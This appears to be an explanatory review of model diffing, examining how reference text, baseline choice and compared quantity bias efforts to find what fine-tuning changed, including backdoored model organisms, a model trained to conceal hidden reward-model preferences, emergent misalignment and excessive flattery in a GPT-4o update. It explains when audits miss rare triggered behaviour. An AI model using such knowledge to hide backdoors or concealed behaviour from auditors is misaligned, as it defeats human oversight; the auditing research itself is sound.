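# How the choice of reference data and baseline model biases model-diffing results

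## What is model diffing, and what must be chosen before it starts?

Model diffing is the comparison of two language models, usually the same model before and after some further training, to find out what the training changed. A language model is a neural network that receives text as a string of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Developers first train it on a vast body of general text (pretraining), which takes most of the computing power. They then train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples (fine-tuning), which can turn a plain text predictor into a chat assistant or teach it a specialty. The resulting model is usually called a "fine-tune".

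Unwanted behaviour can arise at the same stage, and ordinary testing may miss it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a search problem, because when a change is subtle and depends on context, the tester has to find the context that triggers it. People also write tests only for risks they have already thought of. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) compares auditing a whole new model to searching for security flaws in a million lines of code. A programmer approving an update, by contrast, reads only the 50 lines that changed.

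Researchers hope that the changes in a language model are similarly few. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) expect the changes to be limited in scope, and so easier to study than the entire model, because fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining. They add that there is still no conclusive evidence for a popular version of this idea, that fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities the model already had. A code diff lists changed lines that a programmer can read, but fine-tuning may change billions of numerical weights by tiny amounts, and a list of those changes means nothing to a reader. Researchers have to decide how to turn it into something readable, and those decisions affect what they find.

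### Where the idea came from

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem of model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018 and to a talk that Chris Olah, the team's leader, gave at a safety workshop in Iceland in 2019. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) gives an early written definition of model diffing as a systematic way of comparing models and determining what differs "from the point of view of high-level concepts and abstractions". Hubinger thought an overseer could use it to follow a model through training.

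In the 2024 note, Lindsey, Olah and colleagues compared model diffing to software review and proposed reviewing a model's safety by looking at what had changed since the last deployed version. Researchers had compared neural networks for decades, but much of that work produced a single score for overall similarity. Lindsey and colleagues wanted a list of particular concepts. They examined Claude 3 Sonnet and the pretrained model behind it with a dictionary of a million entries, and found between four and five thousand entries specific to each model. They could not readily interpret most of these entries, and they called the results very preliminary.

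Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, report that Anthropic used model diffing for the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, to track how, during training, the model began to show signs of recognising evaluations. They also suggest that model diffing could have flagged the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o before release, but they did not run that comparison.

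### What there is to compare

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector, often thousands of numbers long, and every layer adds to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the residual-stream activation, or h. Many concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors, so activations from a text about baking have larger components along some directions than activations from a text about law.

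A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, smaller network that rewrites a model's activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a fixed direction and a strength that varies by token. Researchers guess a latent's meaning from the texts on which it is strong. A crosscoder is an SAE for two models at once. It uses one set of latents for both models but gives each latent a separate direction in each model. Researchers compare the lengths of the two directions to classify the latent as shared by both models or specific to one. A difference SAE (diff-SAE) takes the fine-tuned model's activation minus the other model's as its input.

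These dictionaries only approximate the models, so a difference in their latents may not be a difference between the models themselves. When a latent seems to belong to just one model, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) advises treating that as a hypothesis, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an old concept and make it look new. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also leave open whether such latents reflect a difference in how the models compute or something more superficial.

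Researchers commonly check a direction's effect by steering. They add a multiple of the direction v to the activations h while the model generates text, replacing h with h + αv, and look at how the text changes. If adding a supposed "refusal" direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, the direction has some causal influence on refusals, though the model may not normally rely on it when refusing.

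The model's final outputs are logits, one raw score per possible next token, which a fixed formula turns into probabilities. KL divergence measures how far apart two models' probabilities are. It is the average, over all possible next tokens, of the logarithm of the first model's probability divided by the second's, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It is zero only when the two models' probabilities are identical.

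LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute and memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices.

### The three choices

Anyone who wants to compare two models through their activations must first choose the reference text to run through them. Kocher and colleagues mostly use general web pages, but switch to a multilingual collection for models whose behaviour depends on the language of the query. They state that different collections can produce different findings. Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoders on a mixture of web and chat data. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, collected activation differences for steering from 10,000 chat prompts and their responses. Researchers must also choose which positions in the text to use, since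 some methods use only the first few tokens.

Model diffing also requires a baseline model to compare the fine-tune with. For a chat model with one extra round of training, the obvious candidate is the same chat model without that round. The pretrained ancestor is another option, but the difference then includes all of the chat training. Szablewski and colleagues distinguish "ancestor" diffing from "sibling" diffing, where the baseline is another model descended from the same ancestor. A company updating a product might use the previous release, and Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models from different developers.

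The remaining choice is which quantity to compare. A crosscoder works on paired activations from the two models. Other methods take the difference between the activations and either average it or train a diff-SAE on it. One can also subtract the weights or compare only the outputs. Kocher and colleagues subtract the logits and count which tokens the fine-tuned model most often favours. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf et al., 2026) tests a method in which a language model reads the two models' answers and proposes hypotheses about how they differ.

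When the model and the data change together, it is easy to confuse their effects. For example, if an SAE trained on a pretrained model and web text needs new latents for a chat model and chat text, the cause could be the new model or the new text. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address this by further training the SAE in steps. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they train it first on the old model with the new data, then on the new model with the old data, and finally on the new model with the new data. Latents that appear only in the final step are the most likely to be products of fine-tuning.

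### Known and unknown fine-tunes

Researchers can check whether a choice misled them when they already know what the fine-tuning changed. They build model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to have a known property, and test whether a method recovers that property. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave an AI agent the results of a comparison without telling it the purpose of the training. A second model, given the right answer, graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking, naming only the topic earned a 2, and higher grades required the particular facts.

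Ordinary released models have no known set of differences to check results against. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge this about their comparison of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and use indirect measures instead, such as whether a latent still has its effect after being translated into the other model.

Kempf and colleagues worked on both kinds. One of their known fine-tunes was a Gemma model that implicitly treated its user as female. Neither of the two methods they tried detected this. The differences that both methods did report were real, but they were side effects of the training. The same two methods also found undocumented differences between a preview and a stable release of Google's Gemini. Those may well be real too, but without a record of what was changed, we can't tell whether they are the main changes or side effects like those in the Gemma case.

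### A constant shift and a conditional change

A little notation shows how the choices can decide which change looks biggest. Write x for a token together with the text before it. The activation difference is

δ(x) = h_ft(x) − h_base(x),

the fine-tune's activation minus the baseline's, at the same layer and the same token of the same text. Suppose that it has three parts:

δ(x) = s + c(x)·v + noise.

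Here s is a constant shift, which appears on almost any text. The vector v is a conditional change, which appears only on certain inputs. The function c(x) is 1 on those inputs and 0 elsewhere. If those inputs make up a fraction p of the reference text and the noise averages out, the average difference is s + p·v.

The fine-tunes of Szablewski and colleagues are similarly conditional, since each trains a model to give a particular reaction to a trigger. One model mentions submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. On prompts without their trigger, the models showed the reaction in only 0.14% of answers on average. How often a trigger occurs depends on the reference text, so military matters will come up often in a naval history but rarely in a random sample of web pages.

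The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with s = (0.2, 0) and v = (0, 4). Where the conditional change v occurs, it is twenty times as large as the constant shift s. The last column gives the mean square, which is the average of each coordinate's squared difference.

| Share of reference text with the condition (p) | Average difference | Mean square of each coordinate |
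|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | (0.2, 0.004) | (0.04, 0.016) |
| 1% | (0.2, 0.04) | (0.04, 0.16) |
| 20% | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.04, 3.2) |

The averages make the constant shift look fifty times as important as the conditional change when p is 0.1%, but only a quarter as important when p is 20%. The order flips at p = 5%. The two models are the same in both rows, and only the text differs. A small sample can also miss the condition entirely. If 1,000 texts are drawn independently at p = 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that none contains the condition, in which case no method that relies on those texts can find v.

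The result also depends on which quantity is measured. Squaring gives more weight to rare, large differences, so training an SAE to minimise squared error can favour capturing them. In the middle row, the constant shift is larger by the plain average, but the conditional change is larger by the mean square.

The choice of baseline also affects the result. Suppose an earlier stage of training moved every activation by (1, 0), and the researcher uses the model from before that stage as the baseline. The average at p = 20% becomes (1.2, 0.8), and the constant part is again the larger one. Suppose instead that the baseline is a sibling with the same constant shift but no trigger. The shift cancels, and only the conditional change remains, however rare it is. "Bias" here means a systematic effect of this sort that comes from the set-up rather than from the models.

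Using more text averages away noise that varies from token to token, but it does not remove the effects of random factors in a particular training run, such as the starting point or the order of the examples, which are present in every activation of the finished model. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers usually compare one baseline with one trained run, and it judges such a difference against the variation between runs.

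Real fine-tunes may not divide so neatly, but the distinction between constant shifts and conditional changes has some basis in how they work. *Why Steering Works* (2026) notes that adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is equivalent to changing the constant term in that layer's formula. The effect of a change to the weights, however, depends on the input. A rank-one LoRA, the simplest kind, is between the two because it always pushes along one fixed direction, but by an amount that varies with the input, as *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) explains in a study of image generators. The result is a constant shift if that amount is similar on all text, and a conditional change if it is near zero except on a few inputs.

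Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found something close to the constant case in a language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on tasks that require it to infer a fact from scattered hints, such as the identity of "City 12345" from its distances to other cities. They recorded the vector that a single-layer LoRA added at each of 40 token positions, 20 in a training example and 20 in an account of the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all these vectors lay along a single line. Used alone as a steering vector, this direction reproduced part of the training's effect, but less reliably than the LoRA did.

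In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues also trained a single vector to make a model choose risky options after a trigger and safe ones otherwise. They added it to the last token of every prompt, whether or not the trigger was present, and the model still told the two cases apart almost perfectly on new examples of the kind used in training. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token draws on, so that a trigger has an effect when it is present. A constant shift at one layer can therefore cause behaviour that appears only under a condition, and a comparison that ranks the shift first may find the source of that behaviour without revealing when it occurs.

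## What can be found on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning?

Someone who doesn't know what a fine-tune learned can't choose reference text on the right topic. The simplest option is to run random web pages through both models and look for any difference. If the training left a constant shift in the model's activations, it should appear there too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (ICLR 2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning often does leave such a shift, and that simple tools can turn it into readable words. Minder, Slocum and their co-authors call this method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

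### From 10,000 web texts to five vectors

The researchers take 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and run the first five tokens of each through the fine-tune and the baseline model. They record the residual-stream activation at the middle layer, where they expect the richest representations. Then they subtract and average, separately for each position j:

δ̄_j = average over all texts x of [h_ft(x, j) − h_base(x, j)], for j = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

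The result is five vectors, one per position. This takes little compute because the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so each model processes only the first five tokens of each text, or 50,000 in total. Averaging reduces the random variation between texts by the square root of their number, here a factor of 100, so even a small constant shift can stand out.

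### Turning a vector into words

The quickest way to read such a vector is the logit lens. A language model's last step computes the logits by comparing the final residual-stream vector with a stored vector for each vocabulary token. The logit lens applies this step to a vector from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers, and ranks the tokens by score. Its weakness is that middle layers may store a concept along a different direction from the one it has at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tries to correct for this by first multiplying the vector by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer moves the final layer on ordinary text. For ADL, the correction helped on hidden behaviours with a telltale word, but not on a model that had learned to comply with harmful requests.

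Patchscope uses the model's own later layers to translate a vector into tokens. Minder, Slocum and colleagues write a prompt that repeats words, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. At the middle layer, they replace the question mark's activation with a multiple of δ̄_j. They then run the remaining layers as usual and read the vector from the tokens the model predicts next. The example words tend to show up among these tokens, so they use three prompts with different words and keep only tokens that rank high in all three.

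They also rescale the inserted vector to the typical length of an activation, try 30 multiples of that length between 0.5 and 200, and have a language model pick the multiple that gives the most coherent tokens. Because of this rescaling, the reading depends on the direction of the shift and not on its size. A tiny shift can give as clear a reading as a large one, so a clear reading is not evidence that the change matters much to the model's behaviour.

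The researchers also steer the fine-tune with δ̄_j at every token while it answers 20 fixed prompts. They search for the largest multiple of δ̄_j at which a language model still judges at least eight of ten answers coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model that had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

In one case, the reading included words that were not in the training data. The model had trained only on number sequences produced by another model that liked cats, and it had picked up that preference, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. Patchscope put most of the probability on an arrow, which reflected the prompt's format, but "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the top ten tokens.

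### The test on 33 fine-tunes

Minder, Slocum and colleagues tried ADL on 33 model organisms, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents asserting a false fact, usually 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Six were trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, which made them behave badly on other subjects too ("emergent misalignment"). Six were "Taboo" models, which play a guessing game by giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The last was the cat model.

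For each model, they took the top 20 tokens from Patchscope and asked GPT-5 mini how many were relevant to the training, giving it a description of the training and a list of frequent words from the data. At the best position, 20% to 80% of the tokens were relevant, depending on the model and the kind of training. Patchscope produced far fewer relevant tokens from the average activations of either model alone. The figures are somewhat inflated, because choosing the best position requires already knowing what the training was about.

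The second test used the AI agent and the 1-to-5 grades mentioned earlier. The agent, based on GPT-5, received the readings from all five positions and both steered and unsteered answers to the 20 prompts. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A competing agent saw only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts but could send up to 50 more prompts.

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
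|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without ADL readings | 50 | 39% | 1% |

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which proposes a rival method, attributes ADL's advantage in some settings to the agent questioning the model. The questions helped, but the middle row suggests that most of the success came from the readings alone.

The gap in the last column is harder to interpret. The abstract describes it as a more than 30-fold improvement in identifying specific details, a ratio that depends on the 1% at the bottom of the column. One model out of 33 would be 3%, so the 1% must be a share of something else, perhaps individual runs. The percentages also depend on the agent. In a single run with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model, the agent with readings and five prompts reached a grade of 2 for 97% of the fine-tunes and a grade of 4 for 60%. Both figures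 are higher than GPT-5's, though GPT-5's grades were averages over five runs. Without readings, the weaker agent reached a grade of 2 for only 12%, even with 50 prompts. The advantage of the readings is therefore much better established than its size.

A grade of 2 requires only the rough topic. For the false-fact models, a 3 requires the exact topic and one key fact in general terms, and a 4 requires about a quarter of the key facts in general terms or a tenth of them exactly. One agent got a 3 for describing the cake-baking model as fine-tuned for technical culinary instruction with scientific cooking terms. An auditor with that description would know to ask about baking, but might still have to find out that the model's baking advice is wrong.

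The grading scale also differs between model families. An agent could earn a 4 on a Taboo model just by recognising the guessing game, which is apparent from chatting with the model. For an emergent misalignment model, the agent had to identify the topic and also say that something about the training was unsafe.

Because language models did all the grading, the researchers repeated it with graders from other companies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.81 for the grades of the agents' descriptions, but only 0.65 for the relevance of single tokens and 0.55 for the choice of Patchscope multiple. GPT-5 mini marked the most tokens as relevant and Claude Haiku 4.5 the fewest, but all three graders found far more relevant tokens in the activation differences than in the models' ordinary activations.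 These checks only compare language models with one another, so they would not reveal a mistake that all the graders share.

### Which tokens carry the signal?

The number five is not special. For the false-fact models, Minder, Slocum and colleagues repeated the analysis at positions up to 128, using three small models. The most informative position varied with the model and the false fact, and later positions generally carried less information. When the agent received readings from only one position, its grades were about the same for each of the first few positions. Its grades were more erratic for later positions, but those readings still contained information about the training.

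The results also depend on the layer. On two small models, the share of relevant tokens rose with depth and was highest at the last layer, while steering worked best from the middle layer. The best choice of layer might therefore depend on whether a researcher wants a word list or steered text.

Early tokens may work so well because, a few words into a web page, the models have little content to respond to. More of the difference between them may then be something the fine-tune adds everywhere. The extreme case is a fixed marker that some models place before every text. Each model's activation at that marker is identical for all 10,000 samples, so any difference between the models there is a constant shift. In Gemma 3 1B, however, Patchscope produced programming-related tokens at the marker even from the baseline model's activations, so the researchers left one fine-tune, about comments in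 computer code, out of their summary.

Chat models have a longer fixed opening, which consists of formatting tokens and often a system prompt (a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant") before the user's prompt. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared the positions in this opening with those in the user's prompt and at the start of the assistant's answer.

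Their reading tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), has two parts. A verbalizer writes a short description of an activation, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. The two train together, and their reward is

r = −2(1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the original vector and the reconstructed one. The reward is 0 for a perfect match and −4 for the opposite direction. Nobody has to label any activations.

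An NLA trains on single activations from one model, so it might not be able to describe a difference between two models. To check, the researchers gave it sums and differences of activations for analogies such as "king − man + woman". When the activations were taken at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected answer, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. This is encouraging, but subtracting one word from another within a model is an easier task than subtracting one model from another.

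The comparison of models covered 20 Taboo fine-tunes of each of four chat models, from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.3-70B, and used 20 prompts unrelated to the game. Each activation difference got four sampled descriptions, and a hit meant that at least one contained the secret word. Hit rates were highest before the user's prompt, at the formatting tokens or in the system prompt. They were mostly below 30% inside the user's prompt, and the start of the assistant's turn was the least informative part. Words about the game itself, such as "hint" and "secret", also appeared most often before the user's prompt, but usually at different tokens from the secret word. A researcher who reads only one position may therefore miss either the secret word or the signs of the game.

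The activations before the user's prompt cannot depend on what the user writes. All 20 prompts therefore give the same vector at these positions, and the hit rate for any one fine-tune is close to 0% or 100%. The average rate at these positions is effectively the fraction of the 20 fine-tunes that produce a hit, so the extra prompts add almost no evidence.

Across all positions, the NLA named the secret word much less often. With one description per vector and prompts that demanded the secret word, it did so in 9.2% of descriptions for seven test fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B. Further training on activation differences from other Taboo models raised this to 35.8%, but the same training raised the rate for Gemma-3-12B only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

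The fixed opening may not count as unrelated text. It has no topic, but Taboo models train on conversations, so similar formatting probably surrounded every training example. The model may have learned to associate the secret word with the chat format. If so, these positions would be less useful for a model fine-tuned on plain documents.

The NLA did less well on emergent misalignment, where there is no single word to find. Blasi Núñez and colleagues reran the agent test on three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B. They also included an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Szablewski and colleagues apply activation oracles to activation differences too. The agent without readings could send the models five prompts, and the other agents could send none.

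| Training data | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | No readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean grade | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA's descriptions usually began by labeling a text's genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned its subject only briefly. The agent treated the recurring label as the main finding. With only three fine-tunes, the ranking is uncertain, but the same differences clearly led to different conclusions depending on which tool described them.

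### What the average leaves out

All of these fine-tunes left something to find on unrelated text, but others may not. As in the earlier example with invented numbers, an average keeps a constant shift at full strength but shrinks a change that occurs only under a rare condition. Using only the first five tokens makes this worse, because the first five tokens of a web page about military history often don't reveal its topic. A condition that takes longer to establish, such as a user's third question in a conversation, cannot occur there at all. Conditional changes in opposite directions can also cancel in the average. Rescaling the average before reading it doesn't help, because this enlarges the constant shift by the same factor.

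Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared how far Taboo training had moved activations on neutral sentences and on demands for the secret word. The median squared distance was roughly three to five times as high on the demands, which means the activations had moved about 1.6 to 2.3 times as far. As a rough estimate, the extra shift on the demands is then at most about 3.3 times as long as the constant shift. If such demands made up 1% of the reference text, they would contribute a vector only about 3% as long as the constant shift, which would be unlikely to show up in the top 20 tokens.

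ADL can still detect a conditional behaviour, but only if the training also affects text that doesn't trigger it. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested ADL on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. One of their models brings up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music. ADL reveals the behaviour (whales) but not the trigger (classical music). When the researchers also trained the models to behave normally on prompts without the trigger, the words that had revealed the behaviour dropped far down ADL's lists.

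Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting, because when every training example shares a topic, representing that topic all the time lowers the training error. Training gains less from this when the new behaviour is limited to a narrow condition. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes backdoors of that sort in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. About 5% of the training examples met the condition, and an equal share covered neighbouring subjects without meeting it and had ordinary helpful answers. A check restricted to the first 20 tokens, or a coarse check of the outputs, could easily miss such a backdoor. The paper's method groups prompts by subject and scores each group. In one case the top groups concerned anxiety, depression and the loss of a family member, which matched the backdoor's condition. This search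 can succeed only if the reference text includes prompts on those subjects.

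## How do the findings change when the reference text changes?

The Activation Difference Lens works on random web pages because it looks for a shift that appears on almost any text. If a fine-tune has also learned things that show up only in Spanish, or only in maths problems, the researcher's choice of text matters. SAE-based methods use text both to train the dictionary and to compare the two models, and the two collections often differ. Kocher and colleagues' method, Diff Mining, has no dictionary to train, so its results show the effect of the comparison text alone.

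### How Diff Mining works

Diff Mining compares the two models' logits at every position in a text. Write x for the text up to that position and v for a token in the vocabulary. The logit difference is

Δ_v(x) = ℓ_ft(v, x) − ℓ_base(v, x),

the token's logit in the fine-tune minus its logit in the baseline. Kocher and colleagues take the first T positions of N texts. At each of these N × T positions they list the K tokens with the largest differences. Call that list S(x). They then count

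s(v) = number of positions x at which v is in S(x),

and report the K tokens with the highest counts. A person or an AI agent reads this list and guesses what the training was about.

Each position adds at most one to a token's count, however large the logit difference there, so a few extreme values cannot push the token to the top. Plain averages and medians of the logit differences mostly gave noisy results or none. Counting makes it easy to spot a token that fine-tuning favours everywhere. In a small Qwen model trained on false facts about cake baking, the logit of "cake" was higher than in the baseline at 29,862 of 30,000 positions in ordinary web text.

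The recommended settings are N = 1,000 texts, T = 30 positions and K = 100 tokens. Kocher and colleagues varied each setting in turn on a version of the cake-baking model whose training data included some ordinary text. The method did well with at least a few hundred texts, about ten positions and 100 tokens. Those minimums come from one small model and one topic, and a change that appears only under a rare condition could need far more text.

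Both models must share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because otherwise their positions and vocabulary entries don't line up. The method doesn't need access to the models' internals, and log probabilities work as well as logits. A log probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for every token at that position, so using log probabilities shifts all the differences at a position by the same amount and keeps their order. However, some commercial services return only the five most likely tokens, and the two models' top fives may hardly overlap.

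### One model, three kinds of text

The most informative test used a model built for auditors to practise on. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on synthetic documents about reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The documents described 52 invented preferences, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. A second round of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, taught the model to act on these preferences. The researchers left five preferences out of that round, so the model had seen those five only in the documents. A third round taught the model to conceal its behaviour, and automated questioning then extracted almost no confessions.

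Kocher and colleagues compared this model with its baseline on general web pages, a multilingual collection of reasoning texts, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The table gives the share of positions at which each token was among the 100 most boosted. If a token is missing from the published list, the table gives the highest share it could have had.

| Token | Web pages | Multilingual text | Maths problems |
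|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | 16.7% | 48.1% |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | at most 4.9% | 6.3% |
| chocolate | 12.5% | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| atomic | 11.5% | 6.3% | 14.0% |
| decimal | 10.8% | at most 4.9% | 12.5% |
| color | at most 7.0% | 16.8% | at most 6.2% |
| odds | at most 7.0% | at most 4.9% | 14.5% |

With web pages as the reference text, the top-ranked token was "AI", which fits the common theme of the beliefs. Kocher and colleagues connect lower-ranked tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. For example, "Kotlin" matches a belief about code in that programming language, "atomic" and the names of several elements match one about quoting atomic numbers, and "decimal" matches one about writing whole numbers with a decimal place.

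Unlike the web pages, the multilingual text brought up the belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. "Color" topped the list, which also included "verde", "violet" and "beige". This belief was one of the five left out of the second round. The maths problems brought up "odds" and "probability", which match a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

Changing the text can also remove earlier findings from the list. "Kotlin", the most frequent programming term on web pages, is absent from the 100 tokens published for the multilingual text. Even "AI" fell from 61% of positions to 17%. How constant a change looks can depend on the text, and a researcher who had used only the multilingual text would have described the model rather differently.

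The counting rule explains why the colour belief was so hard to find on web pages. Suppose fine-tuning boosts "color" only after Spanish text, and Spanish makes up 1% of the collection. Then "color" can appear at no more than 1% of positions, even if it makes the top 100 every time. That is well below the 7.0% reached by the 52nd most frequent token on web pages. More pages of the same kind would not help, because the limit depends on the share of Spanish, not the amount of text. "Kotlin", by contrast, appeared at 15% of positions on pages that mostly have nothing to do with programming, so the training must have boosted it well outside the situations that the belief describes.

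The three texts differ in genre as well as in language and subject, since the multilingual text in the table is translated reasoning rather than web pages. But Kocher and colleagues also report colour words with other Spanish or multilingual text, including web pages in many languages, so language is the more likely cause.

The lists are also harder to interpret without knowing the beliefs in advance. On web pages, "for", "in" and "to" each appeared at about 7.6% of positions, slightly more often than "Perl", which Kocher and colleagues match to a belief about Perl scripts. Near the bottom of the list, frequency therefore no longer separates the meaningful tokens from the filler, and a reader has to pick them out by meaning. The researchers had the list of all 52 beliefs when they did their matching. With so many subjects to choose from, tokens like "Tech" and "math" could match by accident.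 Running the same count on an unrelated fine-tune of the same Llama model would show how often that happens. An auditor without the list might well notice the tokens about chocolate and chemistry, but couldn't tell from "aluminum" that the model inserts atomic numbers into its answers.

Changing the counting rule also changes the findings. In one variant, a token gets a vote wherever its difference is positive, even if it isn't in the top 100. This favours tokens with small but steady boosts. On the 52-belief model, it produced "HTML" and "Liter", which match beliefs about redundant tags in web code and about spelling out units.

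Kocher and colleagues recommend general web pages as a first pass, and a more varied collection where possible. An auditor who already suspects a topic can assemble text about it. Only a varied collection guards against missing topics that nobody suspects yet, but each kind of text then makes up a smaller share of the whole. Making a separate list for each collection, as in the table, avoids that dilution.

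### Separating topics

A single list mixes everything the model learned. To separate the topics, Kocher and colleagues put the logit differences into a matrix M with one row per position and one column per token. They keep the K largest positive values in each row and set the others to zero. They then look for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, such that

M ≈ W·H.

Each row of H represents a topic as a weight for every token. Each row of W gives the strength of every topic at one position. The researcher chooses the number of topics, and an algorithm adjusts W and H to reduce the squared error. This method, non-negative matrix factorisation, is a standard way to find topics in collections of documents. An optional term penalises overlap between the topics' tokens.

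They tried this on a model trained on two sets of false facts, one about cakes and one about comments in computer code, and asked for five topics. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained coding words and a stray "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which resemble the headings of the synthetic training documents. The remaining two grouped tokens by form. One contained mostly lower-case word endings, and the other contained words with the same capitalisation and spacing. The method separated the two subjects, but most of its topics were about formatting, and someone who didn't know the training data would have had to work out which topics mattered.

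The separation also depends on the reference text. If the same K tokens ranked highest at every position, with the same differences, all rows of M would be identical and a single topic would describe them perfectly. The algorithm can separate cakes from code only because some contexts bring out one more than the other. A uniform collection of text may therefore be enough to detect that something changed, but not that there were two changes.

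### OpenAI's persona latents

Text plays its other role in training an SAE. The SAE's dictionary depends on the text its makers ran through a model, and a later comparison can only use the latents in that dictionary. A well-known example is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025), which sought to explain emergent misalignment in versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad advice.

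They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, using activations from the middle layer of the pretrained GPT-4o. They chose pretraining text because they expected the representations behind this kind of generalisation to form during pretraining. They then applied the SAE to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning on bad advice. Their comparison text was a set of 44 prompts likely to draw out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. The procedure had three steps:

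1. Average each latent's strength over the prompts in both models, and rank the latents by how much they rose.
2. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
3. Adjust the steering strength for each of the 40 so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent, and select the ten that control misalignment most strongly.

The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" latent, and several of the others concern sarcasm. The toxic persona latent is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text, and on offensive passages and jailbreak prompts in chat text. The label a latent gets therefore also depends on which text it is examined on.

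Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the 44 prompts favoured the method, because other researchers had written them to reveal this behaviour. So Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data, using 100 random examples from each of nine datasets.

| Latent | Rank on the 44 prompts | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
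| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

The first four rows are the latents that steer misalignment most strongly, and all four stayed in the top 100 out of 2.1 million. Two of the ten would have dropped out before the steering step. This is a good result for the method, but fine-tuning data is not neutral text, and an outside auditor rarely has it. Wang and colleagues also tried ordinary instructions unrelated to misalignment. The latents' activity on these distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones less well than their activity on the 44 prompts. The steering step is still needed to test the behaviour, even when the text changes.

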